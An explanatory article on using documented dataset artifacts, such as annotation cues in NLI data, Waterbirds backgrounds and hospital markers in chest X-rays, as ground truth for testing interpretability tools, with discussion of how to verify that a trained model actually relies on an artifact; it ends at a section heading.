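# Using Documented Dataset Artifacts as Ground Truth for Testing Interpretability Tools

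## What is a dataset artifact, and why test interpretability tools on one?

Interpretability tools are meant to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A training algorithm adjusts the network's many numerical weights until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, and nobody can work it out just by inspecting the weights. This is why the tools are needed, and also why they are hard to check. Suppose a tool marks the beak in a photograph as the reason a classifier answered "gull". The classifier may indeed depend on beaks. Or the tool may highlight beaks because they have sharp edges, regardless of how the classifier uses them, and its user may accept the result because people also recognise gulls by their beaks. Deciding between these explanations requires independent knowledge of what the classifier relies on, which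 ordinarily nobody has.

Many training datasets contain artifacts, which are cues that predict the right label for accidental reasons, such as a habit of the people who wrote the examples or the place where someone took the pictures. A network trained on such data can score well by using the cue. If researchers have already documented the cue, they know something the network may have learned before they apply an interpretability tool, and they can check whether the tool finds it. The artifact therefore seems to provide ground truth for at least that one question.

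### The definition

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour et al., 2021) gives a definition that fits most of the literature. Let f(x) equal 1 if an input x has a certain feature and 0 otherwise, and let y be the label. Let D be the distribution that produced the training data, and D* the distribution of the task the model is meant to learn. The feature is a dataset artifact if f(x) and y correlate in D but not in D*.

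D* is an idealisation, since nobody can sample from it directly. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest approximating it by imagining well-trained annotators, with all the relevant expertise, who label a careful sample of the cases the model will be used on in practice. So a feature is an artifact only relative to some view of what the task is. For example, researchers use IMDB film reviews to train classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and some of these reviews include the writer's own mark out of ten. According to Pezeshkpour and colleagues, Ross and colleagues observed in 2021 that changing this number often flips a classifier's prediction. The number is an artifact if the task is to infer sentiment from prose, but someone who only wanted the reviews sorted would call it the best evidence available.

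The same work separates granular artifacts from abstract ones. A granular artifact is a discrete unit of the input, such as a single word or the mark out of ten. An abstract artifact is a higher-level pattern, such as how much vocabulary two sentences share. The difference matters for testing because a tool that highlights words can highlight a number, but highlighting any single word can't show how much vocabulary the sentences share.

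An artifact is a property of data, not of a model. Reliance is the degree to which a trained model's output changes because the artifact is present, and it needs separate evidence. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) makes this distinction in its title.

### Artifacts in text

The best-documented artifacts in text come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts, or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). Most early work used two large datasets, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with about 550,000 sentence pairs, and its successor MultiNLI (MNLI), with about 425,000 pairs from a wider range of genres. For both datasets, paid crowdworkers received a premise, which in SNLI was a photo caption, and wrote three hypotheses,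 one for each label.

Writing hundreds of such sentences encourages shortcuts. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis says that at least three people are on the dock, which leaves out their sex and gives a less exact number. The neutral hypothesis adds that she sells the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradictory one denies that she is taking money. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to illustrate three habits that recur across the dataset. Annotators make entailed hypotheses vaguer than the premise, add a purpose to neutral ones, and use negation in contradictory ones.

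To measure how much such habits reveal about the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier that is given the hypotheses and their labels but not the premises. A hypothesis alone does not determine whether an unknown premise entails it, so if the dataset represented the task faithfully, this classifier should do little better than always choosing the most common label. They used fastText, a simple program that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, against 34.3% for the most common label. On MNLI it reached 53.9% on test sentences from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on sentences from other genres, against about 35% for the most common label.

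Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues independently ran the same test in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), using a recurrent neural network, which processes words in order. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and 55.5% and 55.2% on the two MNLI development sets. These scores are only slightly higher than fastText's, which suggests that most of the artifact is in the choice of words rather than their order.

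Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets in all, including these two. On six of them, the hypothesis-only classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MNLI, the two whose hypotheses people had been asked to write. On the other four datasets it did no better than the most common label. It is unclear whether one of the six gains reflects an artifact. In a dataset about the roles that things play in events, the classifier could guess that experts are sentient and that a campaign is not. This is also true outside the dataset, so it would presumably hold in D* as well, and Poliak and colleagues treat it as a different kind of bias from a writer's habit. In another dataset, the classifier seems to have exploited bad grammar. The builders had produced many of the non-entailed sentences by swapping in a word that did not fit. In a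 hand-checked sample, 88% of the sentences that the classifier correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, against 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed.

The method has changed little since. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes the same baseline with ELECTRA, a pretrained language model, in place of the older networks. ELECTRA encodes the hypothesis, and a final layer turns that representation into probabilities for the three labels.

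A baseline score shows that a dataset leaks its labels without showing which words leak them. For that, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label in the training set:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ]

The quantity is zero when the word and the label occur together as often as chance would predict, and it grows as they occur together more often. The researchers added 100 to every count to keep very rare words from topping the list. Generic terms such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment, modifiers such as "tall" and "sad" with neutrality, and "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" with contradiction. "Cat" indicates contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many of the captioned photographs show dogs. Poliak and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of a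 word's appearances that fall under one label. They counted "Nobody" 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. Most captions describe somebody doing something, so a worker can contradict nearly any of them by writing that the person is sleeping.

The instructions may be partly to blame. The example in the SNLI guidelines changed two dogs running through a field to "animals outdoors" for the entailed sentence and added "to catch a stick" for the neutral one, and workers seem to have copied both techniques.

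A dataset can have an artifact even when every example is labeled correctly. Hypotheses with "nobody" that are labeled as contradictions really do contradict their premises, but the word predicts the label because so few hypotheses containing it are neutral or entailed. This makes artifacts hard to remove after the fact. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, creating an artifact in the opposite direction. Collecting the data differently may work better. Hypothesis-only models do well on SNLI and MNLI but poorly on the adversarially collected dataset in *Adversarial NLI* (2019).

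Still, a poor hypothesis-only score does not certify a dataset as clean, since the baseline can detect only artifacts that sit entirely within the hypothesis. Word overlap depends on both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, approached it from the other end, starting with guesses about what a lazy learner might do. They named three heuristics, each a special case of the one before:

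- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This fails when "The doctors visited the lawyer" becomes "The lawyer visited the doctors".
- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. This fails for "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced".
- Constituent: the premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

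They then counted how often each heuristic gives the right label in the MNLI training set. Lexical overlap is right in 2,158 cases and wrong in 261, the subsequence heuristic is right in 1,274 and wrong in 72, and the constituent heuristic is right in 1,004 and wrong in 58. Of the 261 exceptions to lexical overlap, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis. A model could handle those with a second shortcut about negation, so the exceptions are weaker evidence against the heuristic than their number suggests.

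On ordinary test data, a model that uses the heuristics gives mostly the same answers as one that uses the sentences' meaning. McCoy and colleagues therefore built a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), to distinguish the two. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where it succeeds and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each template, for 10,000 per heuristic. They chose a vocabulary in which every noun is a plausible subject or object for the verbs, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just for being absurd, and they used only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in the relevant grammatical pattern. A model that follows the heuristics always answers "entailment", so it scores near 100% on the half of HANS where the heuristics succeed and near zero on the half where they fail. The four models in the original study scored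 roughly this way.

### Artifacts in images

In photographs, certain objects tend to appear against certain backgrounds, such as fish in water and insects on leaves. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) set out to measure how much class information the background carries in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They grouped part of it into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect, vehicle and fish, and called the result ImageNet-9. They then edited the images to remove the objects. In one variant they blacked out the rectangle containing the object, and in another they filled that rectangle with tiles of the surrounding background. In a third they cut out the object along its outline, which leaves a silhouette that may itself be informative.

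Training on these background-only pictures is the visual counterpart of a hypothesis-only baseline. The classifiers reached around 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. To test how a classifier uses the background when the object is also present, Xiao and colleagues cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random class. The difference in accuracy between these two sets is the "BG-gap". Both sets involve the same cutting and pasting, which could itself have caused a drop in accuracy if the random set had been compared with untouched photographs.

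Medical images supply a case with higher stakes, and a less tidy one. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, and at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) only 1.2%. Pool the two, and Mount Sinai supplies little more than a quarter of the images but over nine tenths of the pneumonia. A trivial rule that ranks each image by its hospital's pneumonia rate, and ignores the lungs altogether, reached an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance.)

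A network can exploit this only if the image reveals the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the source and found that it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two sites. Heat maps of the regions that drove its answer highlighted the corners, where technicians place a metal token that marks the patient's left or right side. The token was far from the only clue. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of about 36 regions each identified the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated emergency-department images from ward images without error. The researchers discovered only by looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one of them stored its images with the colours inverted.

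This makes the X-rays hard to use as ground truth. A tool that highlights the token has found something real, but one that highlights a patch of plain chest may also be right, because that patch carries traces of the scanner too. A heat map also helped identify the token originally, so finding it again with a similar heat map would be weaker evidence than it seems.

The text artifacts, the ImageNet backgrounds and the hospital markers are all natural: nobody intended them, and researchers had to measure their strength afterwards. The sentences in HANS come from templates, but the artifact they expose occurs naturally in MNLI. Waterbirds, probably the most widely used image dataset in this field, is instead a composite of real bird photographs and real background photographs, and researchers chose how often to pair each type of bird with each type of background.

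### A worked example: Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset from two existing collections. The first contains photographs of birds, with masks showing which pixels belong to each bird. The researchers labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They used the masks to cut out each bird, then pasted it onto a scene from the second collection, either water (an ocean or a lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each kind appears equally often on both backgrounds.

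The label is the kind of bird, so the background is a dataset artifact by construction. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) lists the number of images for each combination of bird and background. The last column below shows the result of a rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for a water background and "landbird" for a land background.

| Combination | Training images | Test images | Background rule |
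|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | right |
| Total | 4,795 | 5,794 | |

The rule is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%, so a perfect bird-recogniser would beat it on only 240 images. On the test set, the rule is right on 2,255 + 642 = 2,897 of 5,794 images, exactly half. A program that always answered "landbird" would do better, scoring 78%, the share of landbirds in the test set.

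The two columns of counts also illustrate the definition of an artifact. In the training set, which stands in for D, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with fewer than 2% of the birds on land. In the test set, which stands in for D*, 22% of the birds on either background are waterbirds, so the background gives no information about the type of bird.

An overall score can still hide the failure. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average test accuracy by weighting the accuracy on each combination of label and artifact by that combination's share of the training data, which would give the background rule 95%. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, prefer plain test accuracy for their experiments, which would give the rule 50%. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination a model handles worst, is more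 informative. It is zero for the background rule under either convention, because the rule gets every waterbird on land wrong.

Natural artifacts can be counted by group in the same way, though with less control. Sagawa and colleagues divided MNLI into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The rarest group, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. For Waterbirds, they could make more images of the rare combinations for the test set, but for MNLI they had to set aside a larger share of the existing data to have enough rare cases to measure. The composite images have a second advantage for testing explanation tools, because the masks record which pixels belong to the bird and which to the background. Their drawbacks are that pasting may leave other artifacts on the birds and that the researchers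 chose the 95% figure themselves.

### The tools

Researchers have tested several families of tools this way, and Waterbirds illustrates what success would look like for each. Feature attribution methods score every word or pixel by its importance to a prediction. If a classifier relies on backgrounds, a good method should give high scores to the water around a gull. Training-data attribution methods rank the training examples by their influence on a prediction, and should return pictures that share the scene rather than the species. Concept-based methods work with a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each input. They represent a human-recognisable concept such as "water" as a direction among those numbers and estimate how much the output depends on it. Circuit analysis traces how particular components inside the network combine to produce an output, and might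 identify the ones that make the output depend on the scenery. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to express the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to name those features, hoping that one represents water. Automated agents are language models that operate such tools or run their own experiments and report their findings in writing. Here, they should report that the classifier relies on the background.

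## Does a model trained on data with an artifact use it?

A classifier trained on SNLI may learn to compare the two sentences and rely little on negation words, even though those words are a documented artifact. A feature attribution method that gives them no unusual weight would then be correct, but a researcher who treats the artifact as ground truth would count the result as a failure. The researcher could just as easily make the opposite mistake and credit a method with finding the artifact when the classifier doesn't use it. For example, a method that highlights short, emphatic words in every sentence, whatever the classifier does with them, would get this credit for highlighting "nobody".

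Avoiding these mistakes takes evidence about the particular model under test. Word and label counts from the training data are not such evidence, because correlation is only one influence on which features a network uses. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. The researchers generated artificial datasets with two features. The core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut feature was at best equally reliable, but the researchers could amplify it so that it took up more of the input's variation. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier might give the shortcut some weight, so they compared each trained network with the best possible classifier for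 the same data.

When the shortcut was amplified enough, networks preferred it even when it was the less reliable feature. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and it grew with depth. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, showed the same bias on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. It relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour was more reliable. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may be why image classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object. Correlations don't measure availability, so ranking artifacts by correlation can give quite a different order from ranking them by how much a model depends on them.

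### Can ignore the premise, or does?

A hypothesis-only baseline is also insufficient evidence that a model uses an artifact. The baseline is a different model from the one being explained, and its success without premises doesn't show that a model given the premises ignores them. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to a person learning a task from examples with the relevant context removed. That person could only learn to exploit the artifacts, but might learn the task properly from complete examples.

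Srikanth and Rudinger trained two copies of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on SNLI. The copy trained on the hypotheses alone labelled 70% of the test set correctly, and the copy trained on full sentence pairs labelled 91% correctly. The premises help, but the second model could have reached 91% by using the premise only where the hypothesis wasn't enough. To test how it handles examples with a strong artifact, they picked ones that either the hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words classifier, which takes little account of word order, already got right. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, one original premise describes a little girl walking an ox through a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. The new premise puts her on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis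 now follows.

One author wrote the edits and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answer. They made 50 for each possible change of label. A model that answered from the hypothesis alone would give the same answer before and after every edit. The full-input RoBERTa usually changed its answer to the right one:

| Original label | Accuracy when the new label is entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
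|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 0.42 | – | 0.78 |
| Contradiction | 0.90 | 0.78 | – |

The model scored about 75% on another 300 edits, for a related task in which it judges whether new information strengthens or weakens a hypothesis. Bag-of-words classifiers scored only 16% on the SNLI edits and 24.3% on the others, so the rewriting had not simply introduced words that gave away the new label.

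Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that a model might be ignoring context, not proof that it is. That seems right, but the artifacts could still have an effect. The six figures in the table average 73%, compared with 91% on ordinary test pairs. Odd or difficult edited premises may explain some of the gap, but the lowest figure fits the annotators' habit of adding a purpose to neutral hypotheses. RoBERTa missed most of the entailments in that case, even though the new premises supported them.

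A later study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023), reached a more mixed conclusion. It replaced the hand-written edits with an automated test. The test takes a sentence pair that a model has labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaces the premise with one from another randomly chosen pair. Two unrelated sentences are neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. The model's attentiveness is the share of answers that change, over five random premises per hypothesis.

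The test depends on random pairs being unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 pairs by hand for each of their ten datasets and found that the expected label was right at least 92% of the time. They dropped SNLI, where it was right for only 70%. Many SNLI captions describe a man or a woman, so two random captions often seem to be about the same person and may contradict each other.

The results varied much more by dataset than by model. On RTE, a small NLI dataset with weak hypothesis-only cues, fine-tuned models changed 97 to 100% of their answers. On MNLI, they changed between 46.9% and 81.8%. On SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset with strong partial-input cues, every model changed more than 97%. Models were attentive to the input when cues were weak, but strong cues were a poor predictor of whether models were attentive.

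The 46.9% deserves some caution because it comes from a version of the language model T5 that labelled only 60.9% of ordinary MNLI pairs correctly. A good hypothesis-only classifier does about as well, so this version may hardly have learned to use premises. But BERT-large, which labelled 86.3% correctly, still gave the same answer for more than a third of the swapped premises.

The two studies differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. The smaller version of RoBERTa changed its answer for 73.4% of the MNLI swaps and gave the right answer for 76 to 78% of the SNLI edits that made a pair neutral. Srikanth and Rudinger stress the three quarters of cases where the model followed the premise, and Elazar and colleagues stress the rest. If an interpretability tool is scored against one answer for the whole model, that answer will be wrong for part of the data, because the model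 uses the premise on some pairs and apparently not on others.

Reliance on an artifact can also change while the training data, or even the model's weights, stay the same. Elazar and colleagues gave GPT-3 worked MNLI examples in its prompt. Its accuracy rose from 53.7% with no examples to 77.4% with nine, while its attentiveness fell from 92.9% to about 62%. By contrast, adding swapped premises labelled "neutral" to the training data raised T5-large's attentiveness from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The two T5 models would make a useful test for an interpretability tool, since one can serve as the control for the other and standard accuracy doesn't distinguish them. However, high attentiveness doesn't show that a model behaves well in general. A randomly chosen premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a model that equates word overlap with entailment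 passes this test easily.

Recent language models bring back the question of what a model can do and what it does. Most of them label NLI pairs from written instructions, with no fine-tuning on the dataset. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight of them on damaged sentences, for example with every noun deleted, and computed the share of above-chance performance that survived:

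R = 100 × (damaged score − chance) / (intact score − chance)

A model whose accuracy falls from 83% to 58% on a three-way task, where guessing gives 33%, keeps half of its above-chance performance, so R = 50. With nouns removed from the text, every system that answers directly kept 36 to 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, but 14 to 29% on Adversarial NLI, whose writers had to fool a strong model. To test whether memorised test items explained the difference, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items with premises from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026. All eight models kept more of their performance on the items written in MNLI's style than on those written to avoid its known cues. Deleting function words, which carry many of those cues, reversed this difference.

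Models can therefore use the artifacts without being fine-tuned on MNLI. It is less clear whether they do so on intact sentences, because a model has little else to go on when every noun is removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis say the result is more informative about the benchmark than about the models. Grok 4.7, the only system that reasons before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on Adversarial NLI, which nearly removes the contrast between the two benchmarks, though it was tested on only 400 items per task.

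### Copies of one model can differ

A finding that one copy of BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, relies on word overlap after training on MNLI can't serve as ground truth for other copies. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed why in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, all from the same pretrained weights. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and in the order of the training examples.

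All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set. They were then tested on HANS, which checks whether a model relies on overlap heuristics or on the meaning of the sentences. On pairs where the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise but does not follow from it, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. On the simplest of these pairs, which swap the subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%. The copies were much more alike on the other HANS categories, so the effect of an artifact does not always vary this much between copies.

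A tool's report of strong reliance on word overlap could be correct for the copy at 5% and exaggerated for the copy at 55%. The verification therefore has to cover the same trained weights that the tool will examine. The variation might well be larger if the pretraining also differed, as McCoy and colleagues conjecture.

### A low score may have another cause

Even for a single model, a HANS score depends on more than the model's reliance on word overlap. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compared HANS with ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. On high-overlap pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis, RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on HANS and 93.6% on MNLI, and BERT-base scored 12.9% and 82.5%.

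One explanation is that HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors". A model may fail on them because it never learned how "probably" affects an inference, even if it doesn't rely on shared words. But the MNLI figures may understate the models' reliance on overlap, since a shortcut based on negation would correctly classify about half of MNLI's exceptions to lexical overlap. The true reliance probably lies between what the two datasets suggest. In the original HANS study, McCoy and colleagues found that adding HANS-like examples to the training data discourages the heuristics. This does not settle the question, because such examples both break the correlation and teach the unfamiliar constructions.

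Joshi and colleagues also point out that some reliance is correct. They define two quantities for a feature and a label:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that, in an example with both the feature and the label, changing the feature would change the correct label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, in an example with neither, adding the feature would make the label correct.

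A director's name in a film review has a low probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. Replacing "Spielberg" with another name doesn't change the sentiment, so it shouldn't change an ideal model's answer. Negation, which every competent reader relies on, has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency. If a premise says that a sum grows over time, the hypothesis that it "will not grow" contradicts the premise, but would not without the "not". The probability of sufficiency is low because plenty of sentences with "not" contradict nothing.

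A researcher can test whether a model uses the name by deleting it and checking whether the output changes. The same test doesn't work for "not", because deleting it can change the correct answer, in which case even a perfect model's output would change. The researcher instead has to test whether the model treats "not" as sufficient on its own, or gives it more weight than its meaning justifies. That requires an edit that removes the word but keeps the relationship between the sentences, which is much harder to write.

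### UNMASK: from correlation to reliance

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to do this for text. It applies a pipeline to BERT and RoBERTa that starts without a list of known artifacts. GPT-4o reads small batches from a sample of 5,000 MNLI pairs with the labels removed and proposes surface patterns. It must write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, for example by testing whether the hypothesis is more than one and a half times as long as the premise. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and GPT-4o repairs it where necessary. On MNLI this produced 625 candidates, and 172 remained after repairs and the merging of duplicates.

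Next, a program runs each pattern on the sample and computes its odds ratio for each label, meaning the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. To pass, a pattern must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and be statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It must then pass again on a held-out 30% of the sample. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten highest-scoring patterns.

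Only now does the trained classifier come in. A screening test looks at pairs where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong, and asks whether the classifier still chooses that label unusually often. All ten patterns passed for both models. This remains indirect evidence, because those pairs may share something else that misleads the classifier. So GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern while preserving the relationship between the sentences. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being told the old label. For every accepted edit, the pipeline computes

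Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

where p is the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern. The pattern counts as used if the average falls by more than 3 percentage points and the fall is statistically significant.

One original hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal can be pagodas "because no one knows this construction style", which the premise contradicts. In the edited version, the temples "cannot" be pagodas because the style "is unknown". This version still contradicts the premise but contains none of the listed negation words.

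These are the ten patterns, with the average shift that Ravuru and Srivastava report for each:

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Shift (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | used | used |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | used | used |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | used | used |
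| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | used | used |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in just one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | used | used |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | used | used |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | used | not confirmed |
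| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | used | not confirmed |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in just one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | used | not confirmed |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | not confirmed | not confirmed |

BERT uses nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa uses six, and these verdicts were the same for three random seeds of each model. The order of the odds ratios does not predict the size of the effects well. The overlap patterns have some of the lowest ratios and the largest shifts, which fits what Hermann and colleagues found about availability.

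The last row does not show that models ignore the pattern, although Ravuru and Srivastava present it that way. The test used only 27 edited pairs, and the average shift was larger than for two patterns that passed. By their own calculation, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. A better example of a correlation that a model ignores is the pattern with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis and a form of "there is" in the premise. On the same 78 pairs, the shift was clear for BERT (p = 0.0025) and absent for RoBERTa (p = 0.91). A tool that reported this pattern for both models would apparently be right about BERT and wrong about RoBERTa.

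Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the pipeline on two sentiment datasets, IMDB and SST-2. It found ten patterns in each, mostly lists of words such as "terrible" and "superb", with average odds ratios of about five. Thirteen of the twenty patterns had enough examples to test, and verification confirmed none of them. The researchers had expected this, since these words express the sentiment that the task measures. BERT may still use "terrible", because the edits preserve the sentiment of the review. They replace one sign of a bad opinion with another, and a classifier that reads both correctly will give the same answer. The researchers also tested only one model with one seed.

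On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the pipeline found that both models use all ten of its patterns. Many of these are mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which are documented artifacts of the dataset. But the largest shift, about 66 points, came from derogatory words such as "idiot", which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. Editing can verify that a model uses a pattern, but whether that pattern is an artifact or legitimate evidence depends on how people define the task.

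CivilComments also allows a comparison between UNMASK and plain word statistics. The ten single words ranked highest by pointwise mutual information were all insults. The ranking recovered none of the eight demographic identities that the dataset's annotators had marked, while UNMASK recovered six and missed "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava used each set of patterns to balance the data and retrained BERT's last layer on it. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 64.8% with the word statistics, to 68.2% with only those words that passed UNMASK's statistical tests, and to 71.8% with UNMASK's own patterns. With product of experts, a different correction method, the word statistics did better than UNMASK, reaching 69.3% compared with 66.0%. Because accuracy after correction depends on how the patterns are used, the list of recovered identities is better evidence of whether a method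 discovers artifacts.

The pipeline can find only patterns that a line of code can express, so it misses topic, tone and style. When a pair contains several patterns, the edit removes them together by default. The Nepal edit removed four, and Δp measures the effect of the whole edit, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat it as an upper bound on what each pattern contributes. The patterns also overlap heavily. For example, a hypothesis that contains "no" matches the general negation pattern, and it matches others as well if the premise has a word such as "is" or "every". The ten rows of the table represent roughly three artifacts: shared words, negation and length.

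The edits also don't always preserve the label. In a human audit of 50 accepted NLI edits, five had drifted in meaning, for instance from "never" to "rarely". These were borderline cases, but even a perfect classifier would become less sure of the old label on such pairs. If one edit in ten changed the label, that alone could lower the average by as much as 10 points, more than half of the shifts in the table. The same edits moved RoBERTa by less than 3 points on three patterns, so drift can't have had that large an effect on every pattern. Other edits are hard for language models to produce at all. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) studied machine-made rewrites of MNLI and found that at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were HANS-style pairs with complete word overlap and no entailment, which best expose the overlap heuristic.

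### A ladder of certainty

Test cases for interpretability tools can rest on four grades of evidence: a documented artifact, a documented artifact verified in the model being studied, a planted artifact verified in the same way, and reliance built into the model.

Documentation alone shows only that the model could have learned the cue from the data. Relying on it takes little effort and makes the test as realistic as possible, since the tester created neither the dataset nor the artifact. But if a tool doesn't report the cue, documentation can't show whether the tool missed it or the model doesn't use it.

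Researchers can remove much of the doubt about whether a model uses an artifact by checking for reliance in the same trained weights they will use to test the interpretability tool. This makes the test only slightly less realistic, since the artifact is still natural and the model is still one that somebody might deploy. However, the check favors artifacts that researchers know how to edit, such as shared words and negations, and an artifact of tone may never get a fair test. Flaws in the edits also distort the estimate of reliance, and the model may depend on other cues that nobody has checked.

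When researchers plant an artifact themselves, they can add or remove it while changing almost nothing else. Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to the end of MNLI hypotheses so that it appeared in 25% of examples, 90% of them neutral, and it can be deleted without changing the meaning. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an equivalent for images, with a coloured square in the corner of some training pictures of dogs. The share of dogs with the square ran from 0 to 100% in 17 steps, with a new network trained for each. As the share rose, accuracy fell on pictures of ships with the square added and on dogs without it, so the networks had learned to use the square. This check is necessary because a network may not learn a planted cue. The network trained at 0% provides a control. However, a coloured square is compact, always in the same place and unlike anything else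 in the picture, so a tool that finds it may still miss an artifact such as a tendency towards long hypotheses. Waterbirds is a compromise between planted and natural artifacts, because it combines real scenery with proportions that researchers chose.

Researchers can be most certain that a model relies on an artifact when they build the reliance in. The background rule for Waterbirds depends on the water because it was written to, and researchers can construct networks whose output has to depend on a chosen attribute. They then don't need an edit or challenge set to establish that the model uses the artifact. But a designed mechanism may be much tidier than one that emerges from ordinary training, so a tool could work on the first and fail on the second.

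## What counts as a correct answer from an interpretability tool?

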